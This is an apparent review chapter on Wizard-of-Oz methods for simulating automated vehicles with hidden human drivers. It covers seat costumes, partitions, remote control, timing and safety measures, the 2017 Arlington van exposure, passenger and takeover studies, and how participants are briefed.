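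Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe (2021), in *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction*, used mirror film to hide the driver of a left-hand-drive Toyota Prius. Cars in Japan normally have the wheel on the right, so the team fitted a dummy wheel there. A decoy sat behind it when the car was supposed to be an ordinary one, and nobody sat there when it was supposed to be automated. The same expert driver drove in both cases, with the same view and controls. That makes mirror film the best disguise for comparing a visible driver with an empty seat, as long as the car stays off public roads. Film on a windscreen darkens the driver's view and may break the rules on window tinting.

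Liu and colleagues did not make full use of this advantage. In the ordinary car, the decoy waved each pedestrian across with a customary Japanese hand gesture. The seemingly automated car had neither a visible driver nor a wave, so pedestrians may have found it harder to understand only because nobody waved.

Tinting the whole windscreen is simpler, but it hides whether anyone is in the car, so pedestrians may assume that a driver is behind the glass.

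The joystick that Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues used in Delft needs no dummy wheel, because the decoy sits behind the real one. The same car can also serve as the conventionally driven car. But their wizard had trouble with speed, so a joystick is worth considering mainly when a team can't get a car with the wheel on the other side, and only on a closed road.

Remote control suits vehicles that have no driver's seat to disguise. Stephenson, Eimontaite and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults' Autonomic Arousal*, drove 37 people, nearly all aged 60 or over, around a university campus in a four-seat pod with two facing benches. An operator walked behind the pod, out of the passengers' sight, and drove it with a hand-held wireless control. The team chose remote control so that the pod would follow the same route and respond to obstacles the same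 way for everyone. To stage an emergency stop, a marshal answered a phone and walked in front of the pod, and the operator stopped it.

The operator could hide behind the pod only because the participants were inside it. Pedestrians would notice someone walking behind it with a control unit, so a team studying them would have to put the operator behind a window or in a parked van. The operator would still need to see the pod's whole path.

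| Disguise | Whom people see | Wizard's controls | Where researchers used it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat costume | Nobody | Ordinary wheel and pedals | City streets in normal traffic; a fenced cycle path at about 10 km/h |
| Car with a dummy wheel on the driver's usual side | A decoy or an empty seat, with the wizard as an apparent passenger | Ordinary wheel and pedals | A dead-end street and a parking garage at 7 to 12 km/h |
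| Dummy wheel, with mirror film over the wizard's side | A decoy or an empty seat | Ordinary wheel and pedals | A closed underground car park at no more than 8 km/h |
| Joystick at the passenger seat | A decoy, with the wizard as an apparent passenger | Joystick | A closed road at up to 25 km/h |
| Remote control | Passengers, and perhaps a safety person | Hand-held wireless unit | A campus route with marshals, at walking pace |

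A team also has to decide whether to advertise the car's automation. The Stanford researchers added fake sensors and stickers. For a study on Maryland highways, Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (*Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, 2026) wrapped a Cadillac in "self-driving" lettering, put an equipment pod on its roof and fitted a lit sign that read either "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF". Schaudt's team left its van unmarked, with no visible laser scanner, so that it would look like a car from ten years later, when sensors would be smaller.

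Props draw attention to the empty seat, so they help when a team wants to study how people behave once they notice it. However, people also react to the props themselves. An unmarked car is better for measuring how many people notice the empty seat, but the team will need many more encounters to observe enough people who do.

On a test track, staff can support the disguise by acting. In *Impact of Highly Automated Vehicle (L4/5 AV) External Communication* (Rossi-Alvarez, Grove and colleagues, 2022), a moderator called the control tower before each run, as if asking someone to program the two cars. People in seat costumes drove both cars.

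### The Stanford Ghost Driver study

*Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016) gives the full account of the trial in which a car lurched at a Stanford pedestrian. The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether the hidden-driver method would work. They took the idea for the costume from a prank video, shaped wire mesh like a car seat, stiffened it with papier-mâché and pulled an ordinary seat cover over it. They covered the mesh around the head with only black see-through fabric, so that the driver kept some peripheral vision. The car was an electric Volkswagen Golf with mock radar units on the front as well as the scanner and stickers.

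The driver trained in three stages. He first drove the course without the costume, using a map. Next he got used to wearing the costume in the area where the car would wait between runs. Then he drove the whole course in costume with no pedestrians around. He repeated each stage until he was comfortable.

The team tested the car at a parking lot exit and a traffic circle on the Stanford campus. At the exit, the car had to cross a busy sidewalk where pedestrians had right of way. The circle was full of cyclists between lectures, and the car went round it several times before leaving. The team skipped the second stage of training at the circle, and it did not interview cyclists there because they were going too fast to stop safely.

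A driver, a coordinator and three interviewers ran the trial, all with two-way radios. They worked from 11 am to 2 pm on three days within a 19-day period in the winter of 2015. The car waited out of the way until the coordinator saw someone walking towards the crosswalk. He then told the driver which way the person was coming from, how far away they were, roughly how fast they were walking and whether they were alone. The driver set off in time to arrive just as the pedestrian was about to cross. Afterwards an interviewer stopped the pedestrian, explained the study and asked for an interview.

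On the first day, the wizard drove cautiously. On the second, he approached faster and stopped later. After stopping completely, he briefly started moving again as the pedestrian was about to step out. The researchers meant the second day's driving to imitate a car that detects pedestrians unreliably.

Four cameras recorded the encounters, one inside the car, two on its roof and one across the street. They captured 67 people, 49 at the parking lot and 18 at the traffic circle, and the team interviewed 30. Most interviewees had noticed the missing driver and believed the car was driving itself.

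Many people looked around for a driver, but nearly all then crossed along what looked like an ordinary path. Only two clearly avoided the front of the car by walking around it. Both did so on the second day, after the car had restarted, and both looked for a driver to work out what the car was going to do. Others slowed down or stopped briefly when the car moved unexpectedly.

People were also lenient with the car. Only one person seemed upset when it crept onto the sidewalk, and that person said they would have reacted much more negatively to a human driver. When asked whether the car had done what they expected, 19 of the 22 people who answered said it had. One said it had behaved like an "insecure driver".

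Rothenbücher and colleagues concluded that most pedestrians will behave normally in front of a car without a driver, and that designers may not need special signals to replace a driver's gaze. Their evidence is suggestive but thin. They did not run the same car with a visible driver at the same crosswalk, so the claim that pedestrians behaved normally depends on the judgement of seven researchers who watched the videos together. The researchers looked mainly at the paths people took, which would not reveal a half-second delay.

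The share of pedestrians who would walk around the car is also uncertain. Even if the 67 people were a random sample, two out of 67 is compatible with a true share of up to about 10%. The researchers do not report how many encounters took place on each day, so readers can't work out how often the jerky driving made people walk around. The pedestrians were on a university campus in Silicon Valley, where people may know more about automation than elsewhere, and only those willing to stop gave interviews.

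The study gives good evidence that the car's movement disturbed people more than the empty seat did. The seat looked empty every day, but people walked around the car only when it moved erratically. This agrees with the later experiments in which pedestrians relied mainly on motion cues. However, the Stanford team changed the driving from day to day, so other differences between the days could have contributed.

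### Making the car and the pedestrian arrive together

The Stanford team found it hard to get the car to the crosswalk at the right moment, because the pedestrian sees a parked car if it arrives early and has already crossed if it arrives late. The coordinator estimated each pedestrian's arrival by eye, after practising with a researcher who played the pedestrian.

Rothenbücher and colleagues also suggest a method that needs less judgement. The driver practises until the run from the waiting place to the crosswalk always takes the same time. The team then marks a point on the sidewalk that is the same time away on foot:

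distance to the mark = walking speed × the car's travel time

If the car needs 10 seconds and people walk at 1.4 m/s, the mark lies 14 metres before the crosswalk. When a pedestrian passes the mark, a spotter tells the driver to go. If the spotter and driver together take a second to react, the pedestrian walks another 1.4 metres before the car moves, so the mark should be at 15.4 metres.

The timing is off for pedestrians who walk slower or faster than 1.4 m/s. Someone walking at 1.2 m/s takes 11.7 seconds to cover 14 metres and arrives 1.7 seconds after the car, while someone walking at 1.6 m/s takes 8.8 seconds and arrives 1.2 seconds before it. These errors shrink in proportion to the length of the run. With a five-second run and a mark at seven metres, the slow walker is about 0.8 seconds late. But a short run gives the car less room to reach a steady speed, and the pedestrian is more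 likely to see it pull out of its waiting place. A planner has to balance the timing error against these problems on the actual street, and set a separate mark for each direction from which people come.

The spotter should send the car when the next person passes the mark, whoever that is. A spotter who waits for people who look relaxed or curious will bias the sample toward them. The team also needs rules for when to call off a run, such as when the pedestrian stops to talk or a child steps off the kerb, and should count the abandoned runs.

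Even when the car arrives at the right time, the pedestrian may not be looking. Some people at Stanford watched the car approach, while others looked at their phones until it reached the sidewalk, which strongly affected how long they took to decide. The team accepted this variation because it was exploring the method. A team measuring crossing onset time should use the video to record when each person first looked at the car.

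Timing is easier with recruited participants, because the researchers control when both sides start. But participants who wait for a signal know that something is about to happen.

### Driving like a machine

Wizards need more specific instructions than "drive like an automated car". Rothenbücher and colleagues looked for a model to copy but found no industry standard, only anecdotes, such as that automated cars drive slowly. They advised researchers to train the wizard in whatever behaviour the research question requires.

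A team could now film a driverless taxi at a crosswalk and use its speed and braking as a target, but it would be imitating one company's software on one street, and the next update might change how the taxi drives. Whatever the model, the instructions should give numbers for the approach speed, the point where braking begins, the stopping point and the wait before the car pulls away. An instruction to begin braking at ten metres is precise enough for another team to repeat, unlike a description such as "cautious".

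Human drivers can follow such instructions only approximately. Fuest, Michalowski and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducibility of Driving Profiles*, had a driver behind a seat cover repeat set trajectories that prescribed how the car's speed should change as it approached pedestrians. The pedestrians understood what the car was about to do 98% of the time when the trajectory met certain criteria, and 26% of the time when it was ambiguous. The driver followed the more complex trajectories less accurately and had particular trouble stopping at an exact point. The researchers concluded that the method can compare trajectories that differ a lot, but not those that differ only slightly in speed or acceleration.

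Stopping at the planned point is difficult because small delays in braking matter. The car in the Swedish parking garage had seven metres in which to brake from about 12 km/h (3.3 metres per second) and stop three metres short of the corner. If the wizard brakes 0.3 seconds late, the car travels another metre before it starts to slow. It then either stops two metres from the corner or has to brake about 17% harder to stop in the right place. Either way, the car looks more aggressive to the pedestrian than planned.

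*Toward Standardizing Wizard of Oz Driving Behavior* (Scheiter, Domes and colleagues, 2021) recommends giving wizards assistive equipment. Some of it can be very simple. In the Virginia test-track study, described in *Allusion Project Overview* (Rossi Alvarez, Klauer and Grove), the drivers approached at 25 mph, took their feet off the accelerator at a mark 100 feet from the intersection and slowed to 10 mph. In other scenarios, orange cones showed them where to brake and yellow cones showed them where to finish a lane change.

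Jenness and colleagues used a Cadillac with Super Cruise, a driver-support system that steers and controls speed on certain highways while the driver watches the road. For the machine-like style, the driver turned it on, kept to the speed limit and hid both hands below the wheel. For the manual style, the same driver kept up with traffic at up to 5 mph over the limit, let the speed vary by about 5 mph and held the wheel high up, where others could see. Across 3,528 passing vehicles, overtaking took about 4.5 seconds when the car had no signs and 5.5 to 6 seconds when it had them. Driving style made a much smaller difference.

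The two styles differed in average speed, steadiness and whether the driver's hands were visible, so the study can't show which of these mattered to other drivers. Super Cruise works only on limited-access highways, so it could not help a wizard at a crosswalk. There, a hidden driver can instead use ordinary cruise control to hold a steady approach speed, then brake at a cone.

Wizards are hardest to keep consistent when they can see the person in front of them. If a pedestrian hesitates, the wizard may slow slightly, and the pedestrian may notice and step out. By the tenth encounter, the wizard may be braking earlier for anyone who looks nervous, and the participant may have learned that this car always gives way. Habibovic and colleagues asked whether researchers could account for this.

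Fixed braking points remove some of the wizard's freedom, although he or she must always be able to stop for safety. It also helps if the wizard does not know which version of the car the pedestrian is seeing, because a wizard who knows that the external display is off may drive more gently to compensate. The Engineer's *Pedestrian study gauges reactions to visual prompts on ghost driven autonomous car* describes a University of Nottingham road study in which a team member in the back seat worked the display. The same arrangement could keep the wizard uninformed, so long as the display isn't visible from the driver's seat.

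Because no wizard drives with perfect consistency, the team has to measure what the car actually did. If the Delft team had not measured speeds, it might have attributed the longer gaps in front of the joystick cars to automation. Rothenbücher and colleagues describe the jerky driving only in words, so nobody can reproduce the run that made two people walk around the car.

A useful log records the car's speed and distance from the crossing many times a second, along with when the brakes go on and where the car stops, all on the same clock as the video. Jenness and colleagues logged the vehicles ahead and behind with a camera-based sensor and radar and averaged the data over one-second intervals. Those intervals are short enough to find tailgating on a highway but too long for a crosswalk, since a car at 25 km/h travels seven metres in a second. With a finer log, the team can exclude runs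 in which the wizard missed the target speed by more than a preset limit, and can check whether braking drifted over a session.

### Protecting people on the road

A costume restricts the driver's view in experiments that involve driving towards pedestrians, so researchers have designed costumes to reduce the risk. The Virginia Tech costume was held together with magnets so that it would come off if the driver leaned forward in an emergency. It had two headrests, one with clear plastic for night and one with darker plastic for daytime, and it fitted drivers of different heights and widths. No driver wore it for more than three hours at a time.

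Rossi-Alvarez and colleagues checked that their costumed drivers had an adequate field of vision before the track study. A planner can do this by having the driver sit in costume in a parked car while a colleague walks slowly around it. The driver calls out whenever the colleague disappears from view, and the team marks the blind areas on the ground. The team then repeats the test without the costume and compares the results. It should repeat both tests with a child-sized target and in the weakest light it expects. The driver should then practise on empty roads. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (2017) reported piloting its van for several months, first in controlled areas, then on quiet roads and finally in a city.

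Low speed provides more protection than any costume design. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly, at 6 m/s², stops in just under 4 metres from 8 km/h, the limit in the Japanese car park, and in more than 14 metres from 25 km/h. If the costume delays the driver's reaction by another half second, the car travels about one metre further at the lower speed and three and a half metres further at the higher one.

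On closed sites, researchers usually also keep participants out of the car's path. The Virginia track team put barricades between participants and moving cars, kept the cars at least a lane's width away and used automatic emergency braking on one of them. *Comparison of Methods to Evaluate the Influence of an Automated Vehicle's Driving* did not let people cross in front of its hidden-driver car, and studied walking in virtual reality instead. Berge and colleagues let cyclists ride past the car but tested at weekends, fenced off the path and posted guards at the entrances. These precautions make the trials safer but less realistic, because participants know they are protected.

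Having a second person watch for danger matters more on an open street, where the team can't fence anyone out. Jenness and colleagues had an observer behind dark rear windows, and the Nottingham team had its display operator in the back seat. Both had other work, though, and someone logging other drivers' faces or switching lights won't reliably spot a cyclist coming up on the right. A planner should give one person, in the car or on the street with a radio, the sole job of watching for danger and calling "stop". The Stanford coordinator was well placed for this, since he could see the crosswalk from outside the car. Stephenson's pod carried a safety person with an emergency stop button, and marshals watched the front and back of the pod and every intersection.

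The disguise can also endanger people outside the study. Drivers who passed the "self-driving" Cadillac made more glances of over two seconds, long enough to travel more than 50 metres at highway speed. Some people in passing vehicles took out their phones to film the car. Jenness and colleagues found no significant rise in tailgating or cutting in close. But a car with no visible driver is distracting, so a team should avoid displaying it at complicated junctions or in heavy traffic.

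### The Arlington drive, permission and police notice

In August 2017, Ford and the Virginia Tech institute tested a van with a hidden driver on public streets in Arlington, Virginia. A light bar on the windscreen signalled that the van was driving itself, about to yield or about to pull away. Ford (2017) reported more than 150 hours of data over about 1,800 miles, with more than 1,650 activations of the signals. The drivers worked when the streets were busiest, around the morning commute and lunch.

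Most people paid no attention. Those who noticed usually stopped to look or took out their phones, and Schaudt said nobody jumped in front of the van to test it, as people had reportedly done with automated vehicles on the West Coast. Ford's *Creating a language for autonomous vehicles* (2019) describes a European follow-up that also tried a rooftop position and two other colours, of which turquoise did best.

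The disguise lasted less than a week. On the evening of Thursday 3 August, the local news site ARLnow reported a van with nobody at the wheel in *SPOTTED* (2017). On Monday 7 August, the television reporter Adam Tuss followed the van for 20 minutes. According to WTKR's *'Driverless' car has hidden driver dressed as a car seat* (2017), he said the driver ran a red light while trying to lose him. When he caught up and knocked on the window, he saw hands and legs coming out of the seat. He asked the driver to pull over and talk, but got no answer. ARLnow reported that someone called the police about the red light and that officers could not find the van.

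The institute published a description of the study that same day, saying that it had included county officials in the planning and that its ethics board had approved the work. When ARLnow had asked the county, its police department, the state transport department and the federal highway agency, their spokespeople had no immediate knowledge of any such testing. Both accounts can be true, because the officials who help plan a study are rarely the ones who answer questions from the press or public.

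The exposure may also have affected the data. The drive continued until 31 August, more than three weeks after the story broke, and some people who saw the van in that time may have known that a man was sitting inside the seat. Ford's September account combines the whole month. A team in that position should analyse the encounters before and after the exposure separately and ask people whether they have seen the story.

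A costumed driver has all the ordinary duties of a driver. The Arlington police said that officers would try to stop the van if they saw it commit a traffic violation. The driver should therefore end the run, pull over and take off the headrest whenever police signal, someone follows the car or a person seems frightened. A reporter following the car is a good reason to stop, since no single encounter justifies running a red light.

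When a hidden driver sits in the normal seat, the main legal question is usually whether they can see the road well enough in the costume. A joystick or remote control raises harder questions because it changes who is driving and from where, and a team may need special approval to use it outside a closed site. If a real automated prototype must carry a backup driver, researchers can only make that person harder to see. In *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2023 crosswalk study with a car that drove itself, the sun visor hid the backup driver.

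Ethics board approval does not give permission to use a road, so the planner should also get written permission from whoever owns the street or campus. The insurer needs a written description of the costume, the modified controls and the plan to drive towards pedestrians, because a policy for ordinary driving may not cover a collision that happens while the driver's view is deliberately restricted.

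Before each day of driving, the police control room should have the car's registration number, the route, the hours and the phone number of someone who will answer at once. The driver should carry a letter with the same details. The owner's press office also needs a prepared reply for reporters. When ARLnow asked the Virginia Tech institute whether it owned the van, a spokeswoman declined to comment, and the reporters went looking for the driver themselves.

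## Simulating automation for people inside the car

Passengers are harder to fool than pedestrians because they may sit a metre from the driver for twenty minutes, while a pedestrian sees the driver's seat through the windscreen for only a few seconds. Passengers also feel how the car brakes, so their judgment of the automation depends partly on the wizard's driving.

Sound can be a bigger problem than sight, because a board hides the driver but doesn't block the sounds of driving. When Bu, Li and colleagues (2024) piloted rides on Roosevelt Island in New York for *Portobello*, the noise of the pedals and steering wheel quickly gave the driver away in complicated traffic, so they decided to tell every participant that a researcher was driving. Other teams have still hidden the driver, or have told participants that someone was there but misdescribed that person's role.

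### Riding behind a partition

Stanford's Real Road Autonomous Driving Simulator is an ordinary car driven on real roads. A two-centimetre-thick foam board taped to the interior separates the driver from the front passenger seat but leaves the driver free to use the mirrors, pedals and gear lever.

Sirkin and colleagues staged each ride from start to finish. The driver was already behind the board when a researcher led the participant to the car from the passenger side. A second wizard waited by the rear door, whom the researcher introduced as someone who monitored the automation. The participant sat in front, facing a dummy steering wheel on the dashboard. During the ride, the second wizard watched the participant through cameras and operated the interface under test from the back seat. Afterwards, the researcher opened the door and kept the participant talking while the driver drove off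 unseen. The drivers wore quiet clothes and had to hold in sneezes.

The team drove 35 people to test devices that used touch to warn passengers of the car's next manoeuvre. One tilted the floor under their feet, one vibrated in the seat back and one pushed against a shoulder. People guessed the manoeuvre earliest with the tilting floor, but none of the devices significantly changed their trust. Trust was high throughout, and about 30% of the answers to "Did you trust the vehicle?" were strongly related to smooth driving. The researchers think the driver's steady, cautious style masked any effect of the devices.

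Any team that tests an interface in a Wizard-of-Oz car faces the problem that a display can do little to reassure passengers if a good human driver has already done so. It helps to ask about trust right after moments when passengers have some reason to worry, such as a merge into heavy traffic, as well as at the end of a smooth ride.

In Sweden, Habibovic and colleagues put the participant in the back seat behind a curtain, with a display showing the road ahead from a camera on the windscreen. They wanted to know whether people in an automated car would like to make some driving decisions themselves. The participant chose a command, such as overtaking, on a tablet, and it appeared on a second tablet held by an assistant in the front. The assistant accepted or rejected it, sent the answer back and signalled the manoeuvre to the driver by hand. Five people rode on suburban roads and a motorway,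 and five others in a parking lot, where the team could repeat events more exactly. Participants felt more in control when the response was quick, and they wanted a clear reason when a command was rejected.

This arrangement hides the driver well, but participants do not sit in the driver's position. They had to imagine sitting in the front of their own car on the way home from work. Ten people are enough to improve a design, but not to measure how much control people want.

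Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring user comfort in automated driving*, used a similar method on public roads in Delft to study what makes a ride comfortable. They chose a wizard because most real prototypes drive slowly on restricted routes, and the slowness may itself be uncomfortable. Shields blocked the participants' view of the driver and the side windows, and three screens showed live video from outside cameras. A small monitor and a voice indicated when the car had supposedly switched between manual and automated driving. The researchers interviewed the 39 participants, 29 of them over 60, before and after a ride of about 20 minutes.

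Four trained drivers shared the work, with instructions to brake gently and keep large distances from other traffic. The researchers introduced them as "safety drivers" who would deal with emergencies. This explained any sound from the front, but participants also knew that a person would step in if needed, so their comfort was with riding in a supervised car.

Camera views can also make people carsick. People tend to feel sick when what they see does not match the movement they feel, as when the picture lags behind the car's braking. A planner should measure the delay between camera and screen before the first ride, and should not blame the driving style for sickness that the screens may have caused.

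Most of these rides lasted minutes, too short for the novelty to wear off. *A Wizard of Oz Study on Passengers' Experiences of a Robo-Taxi Service* (2020) offered ten people a simulated robotaxi to use as needed for a week, and recorded 33 rides on video. A curtain closed off the driver's seat. According to *A Wizard-of-Oz Shuttle as an Experimental Platform for Research*, passengers began by speaking a wake word, and the driver answered as a commercial voice assistant would. The set-up is useful for studying a service, such as how people book and share it, although an average of three rides each leaves little time to form habits.

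### Passengers who cannot see the driver

Passengers who are blind depend less on a visual disguise and more on the sound and movement of a real ride. Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, used a real car because driving simulators are mainly visual. They drove 16 blind and low-vision people, seven of them totally blind, in six groups around a fixed route in an eight-seat Kia. The driver kept to the speed limits and did not speak to the passengers, while a moderator in the third row led the discussion.

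Participants began with what the researchers call "faith" in fully automated vehicles, but during the ride they wanted several layers of information, preferably by voice, before they would trust one. After the ride, the team handed out objects representing different touch signals, including a vibrating coin, a heat pad and a lump of Play-Doh. Participants saw little use in touch signals unless they could tell what the signals meant and how to respond.

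Participants in the Australian study stated their preference for voice in discussions, without having felt a working touch signal in a moving car. Stanford's passengers had felt one, a tilting floor that gave them early warning. The Australian result is therefore a good reason to offer speech first, but weak evidence against touch. The discussions also took place in groups of up to three, where one confident speaker can influence what the others say.

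The deception depended mainly on the driver staying quiet, and people who rely on hearing may be more likely than others to notice a foot on a pedal. Researchers who want blind passengers to believe the car is driving itself should test the ride with blind listeners first, since sighted colleagues may miss sounds that reveal the driver.

### Handing the controls back and forth

Many questions about automated cars concern a person who sometimes drives. At Level 3, the system may issue a take-over request, a signal for this person to take over driving. A participant behind a foam board can't take over because the real controls are on the other side.

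The cheapest way to simulate automation for people inside the car is *Marionette* (2017), a kit of off-the-shelf parts for an ordinary passenger car. It links the wizard's controls to a false set in front of the participant. The participant learns from the false controls what the car is doing. When the participant turns the false wheel or presses a false pedal, the wizard receives a cue to do the same with the real controls.

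The participant never steers, so the car responds only after another person has noticed the cue and acted on it. Marionette can therefore record when and how people try to intervene, but not how well they would have driven afterwards. A false steering wheel may also be dangerous. Zou, O'Hern and colleagues (2021) left one out of the car described in *On-road virtual reality autonomous vehicle (VRAV) simulator* because it would have covered the front passenger's airbag.

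With duplicate controls, the participant and the wizard each have a working wheel and pedals, so the participant can really drive. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, published in 2024, describes a Volvo XC90 with a second steering wheel and pedals in the middle of the back seat. The participant sat in the normal driver's seat and drove at first. When automation became available, a tone sounded and the instrument panel displayed "Autopilot available". The participant pressed two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds, a voice confirmed that the autopilot was active, and the wizard took over driving from the back seat. When the car came to the end of the stretch that the automation could supposedly handle, such as at a motorway exit, it issued a take-over request.

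Participants could see the wizard's head and shoulders but not the second set of controls. The researchers said the wizard was there for safety and would intervene only if necessary. In *Do you trust me?*, a Virginia Tech study with a similar arrangement, the researcher was more open, telling participants that a rear driver had a second set of controls and could use them in an emergency or to "augment the automation". After practising in a parking lot, participants went through 20 changes between manual driving and two levels of automation on public roads.

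The European project L3Pilot used duplicate controls on the city motorway around Gothenburg. Streubel (2020), in *Wizard of Oz design for testing automated driving on public roads*, describes a three-person crew. The participant was responsible for the car when the automation was off, the wizard drove when it was on, and an experiment leader supervised. Thirty people made two trips, one in each direction. The wizard could drive for only a limited time, so automated stretches alternated with manual ones. After the drives, participants expressed interest in doing other things, such as texting, while the car drove. Those who felt safe also tended to trust the system. The participants were ordinary drivers rather than test drivers, but they all worked for Volvo Cars, which may have made them more willing than most to trust a Volvo.

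*Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, 2023) probably drew on the same drives. Each of the 30 participants received four take-over requests, each after five or six minutes of automated driving during which they could do other things. All of them switched the automation off within ten seconds, but they differed in the order and speed with which they moved their eyes, hands and feet back to driving. Where they were looking when the request came affected their response more than how many requests they had already received.

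A car travelling at 80 km/h on a motorway covers about 220 metres in ten seconds, so a takeover request that comes when the hazard is already in view may be too late for the slowest drivers. But the requests tested were not urgent, and people may respond faster when they can see a reason to hurry.

The automated stretches were also short. Streubel reports a related test-track study with 17 drivers that compared 4.5 minutes of automation with 14 minutes. After the longer period, drivers took about half a second longer to take over, and four failed to switch the automation off at the first attempt. Someone who has been reading for an hour would therefore probably respond a little more slowly than drivers did after five-minute stretches on the road.

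### If participants know about the wizard

Because hiding a driver inside a car is so difficult, planners need to know how much it affects the results if participants find out. The most direct test is *Only Trust a Hidden Wizard*, by Kotsios, Asteriou and Wintersberger, the laboratory study in which results were similar whether or not pedestrians could see the person with the remote control.

This is encouraging, but similar results can also come from a small sample or from the study design. Each participant encountered the vehicle both with and without a visible wizard. Anyone who saw the wizard first would still have known about the wizard in the second condition, which would make the two conditions look more alike than they are.

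The researchers warn that simulated errors are harder to interpret. This is probably because participants who know about the wizard can easily attribute an odd stop to a person. They may think the wizard made a mistake or is testing them, so their trust in the supposed automation need not fall.

Passengers have more at stake than people in a laboratory, because they are in real traffic and know that a person is driving. In the study by Bu and colleagues on Roosevelt Island, one participant said, "I forgot to pretend that this was an AI driving the car". The average trust rating was 3.7 out of 5 on the road and 3.5 in a laboratory simulator, and the statistical test favoured no difference. The researchers suspect that some people on the road were rating how much they trusted the researcher to obey traffic laws.

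A visible wizard therefore seems acceptable for questions that do not depend on who is driving, such as whether a display is readable or whether a passenger can work out how to cancel a trip. Trust ratings from such a ride are much harder to use, and they mean very little if the ride includes a staged mistake.

### What a wizard cannot stage

Wizards can make a ride unpleasant without making it dangerous. *A Wizard-of-Oz Shuttle* describes a vehicle that a person drives according to set profiles, from comfortable to sporty to risky. A wizard can also refuse a command or stop without explanation. But wizards can only act out failures that someone has already imagined. If a computer mistakes a cyclist's shadow for a wall, the car may behave in a way that no researcher would have thought to script. Wizards also see the road and will avoid a collision, so participants never find out what happens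 when nobody corrects a mistake.

Unsafe returns of control are also difficult to study on public roads. To learn whether a distracted driver can avoid a crash, researchers would have to hand over the car just before a hazard, which would put other people at risk too. Streubel advises moving safety-critical events to a test track. In one track experiment that he reports, drivers spent 30 minutes in a car that steered and controlled its speed while they remained responsible for watching the road. Then the car in front moved aside to reveal a balloon car or a bag, though no ethics board would allow this test with a real stationary car. All the drivers had looked at the road most of the time, but 28% hit the obstacle.

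Researchers use driving simulators when even a track is too risky. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, participants could sleep in a seat reclined to 45 degrees and then had 30 seconds to take over before the car stopped. In *Highly automated driving*, drivers who might be reading a text had only eight seconds to take over.

Simulators also let researchers study how people respond to bad automated driving. In a Stanford simulator, wizards deliberately drifted within the lane, cut across a sidewalk and came too close to people and cars while 12 design experts sat at the wheel. The experts forgave small faults and gently corrected them. After worse ones, such as following another car too closely, they tended to switch the automation off and refuse to turn it back on. Sirkin and colleagues found that trust could recover, for example after the car warned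 that another vehicle was about to cut in.

A virtual-reality headset can show staged dangers to people riding in a moving car. Zou and colleagues drove 28 people along a one-kilometre road at Monash University in Australia. Participants saw either the real road from behind a partition or a virtual copy of it, in which the driver's seat was empty and the speed humps matched the bumps they felt. They also tried two versions in the laboratory.

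| Set-up | Sense of physical space (out of 5) | Resemblance to real life (out of 5) | Engagement (out of 5) | Sickness score (out of about 79) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real car with partition | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Real car with headset | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| Laboratory simulator with screens | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Laboratory with headset | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 14.5 |

The headset made people feel sicker, though sickness scores were low in all conditions and the team had excluded people with a history of motion sickness. Real movement made the virtual scene only a little more realistic. So a headset in a moving car is worth using mainly when a study needs both the forces of a real ride and an event too dangerous to stage with real people.

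In a study by Bu and colleagues, 32 participants rode past 15 crosswalks wearing a headset that showed the real street with virtual pedestrians added. A black virtual panel hid the driver. The car stopped at each crosswalk, and if a pedestrian was approaching, it prompted the participant by phone to say whether it was safe to go on. The driver moved off only after checking the real road. The participants also did the same task in a laboratory simulator.

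At the first crossing where a pedestrian stepped out, 11 participants told the car to go too early, and six virtual collisions followed. With real pedestrians, a researcher would have had to stop each of those runs. But these results are weak evidence of how often passengers would make this mistake in a real car, because participants knew that nobody could be hurt and 14 of the 32 made different decisions in their second session.

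## What to tell participants and how to check what they believed

Bu and colleagues told their passengers in New York that a researcher was driving. Teams that keep the wizard secret have to decide whether to mention automation at all. People who hear nothing about it may think the car is an ordinary one with a careless driver, while those who expect a self-driving car may watch it more closely than they would on their way to work. Every team also has to find out afterwards what participants believed, because someone who was sure that a human was driving was not reacting to an automated vehicle.

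### What to say beforehand

Passers-by who don't know about the study, like the Stanford pedestrians, behave most naturally. Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) filmed 520 such passers-by as they met a hidden-driver car on the University of Nottingham campus for *On face value*.

However, researchers learn little about each passer-by. Four members of the Nottingham team stood along the route and offered pedestrians a code for an online survey. Only 64 people answered, about one for every eight filmed, and for practical and privacy reasons the team couldn't match answers to people on the video. It therefore couldn't tell whether people who believed the car was automated crossed differently from those who didn't. The team had also sought out people who reacted noticeably to the car, so respondents had probably paid it more attention than the average pedestrian.

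Researchers can question recruited participants after every encounter and still tell them nothing about automation. Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues did this in Delft to imitate a time when automated cars have just arrived and nobody has trained the public to deal with them. Habibovic and colleagues did the same on the Gothenburg street, but some pedestrians couldn't make sense of the empty seat, so the team concluded that it should have mentioned automation.

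Whether to tell participants that the car is automated depends on what a team wants to know. A pedestrian who meets a driverless car for the first time on a real street may be just as confused as an uninformed participant, and a study of first encounters needs to capture that confusion. But if the aim is to measure how safe people feel around automated cars, leaving participants uninformed makes the ratings invalid, because some people will think they are rating a human driver.

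Telling participants that they will meet an automated car avoids this confusion but makes them think about automation. A team can still avoid mentioning the feature it is testing. Before their parking garage study, Habibovic and colleagues ran a small experiment with nine pedestrians who knew that an automated car was coming but had heard nothing about the lights on its windscreen. Eight noticed the lights but couldn't work out what they were for until the researchers explained them.

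The briefing can also leave open who is driving. In the video experiment *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), participants read that the approaching vehicle might have a human driver or might drive itself with nobody inside, and that it might or might not give way. This wording suits a trial that mixes visible drivers and empty seats, but it also encourages participants to look for the driver, as the Delft cyclists did once they had been told.

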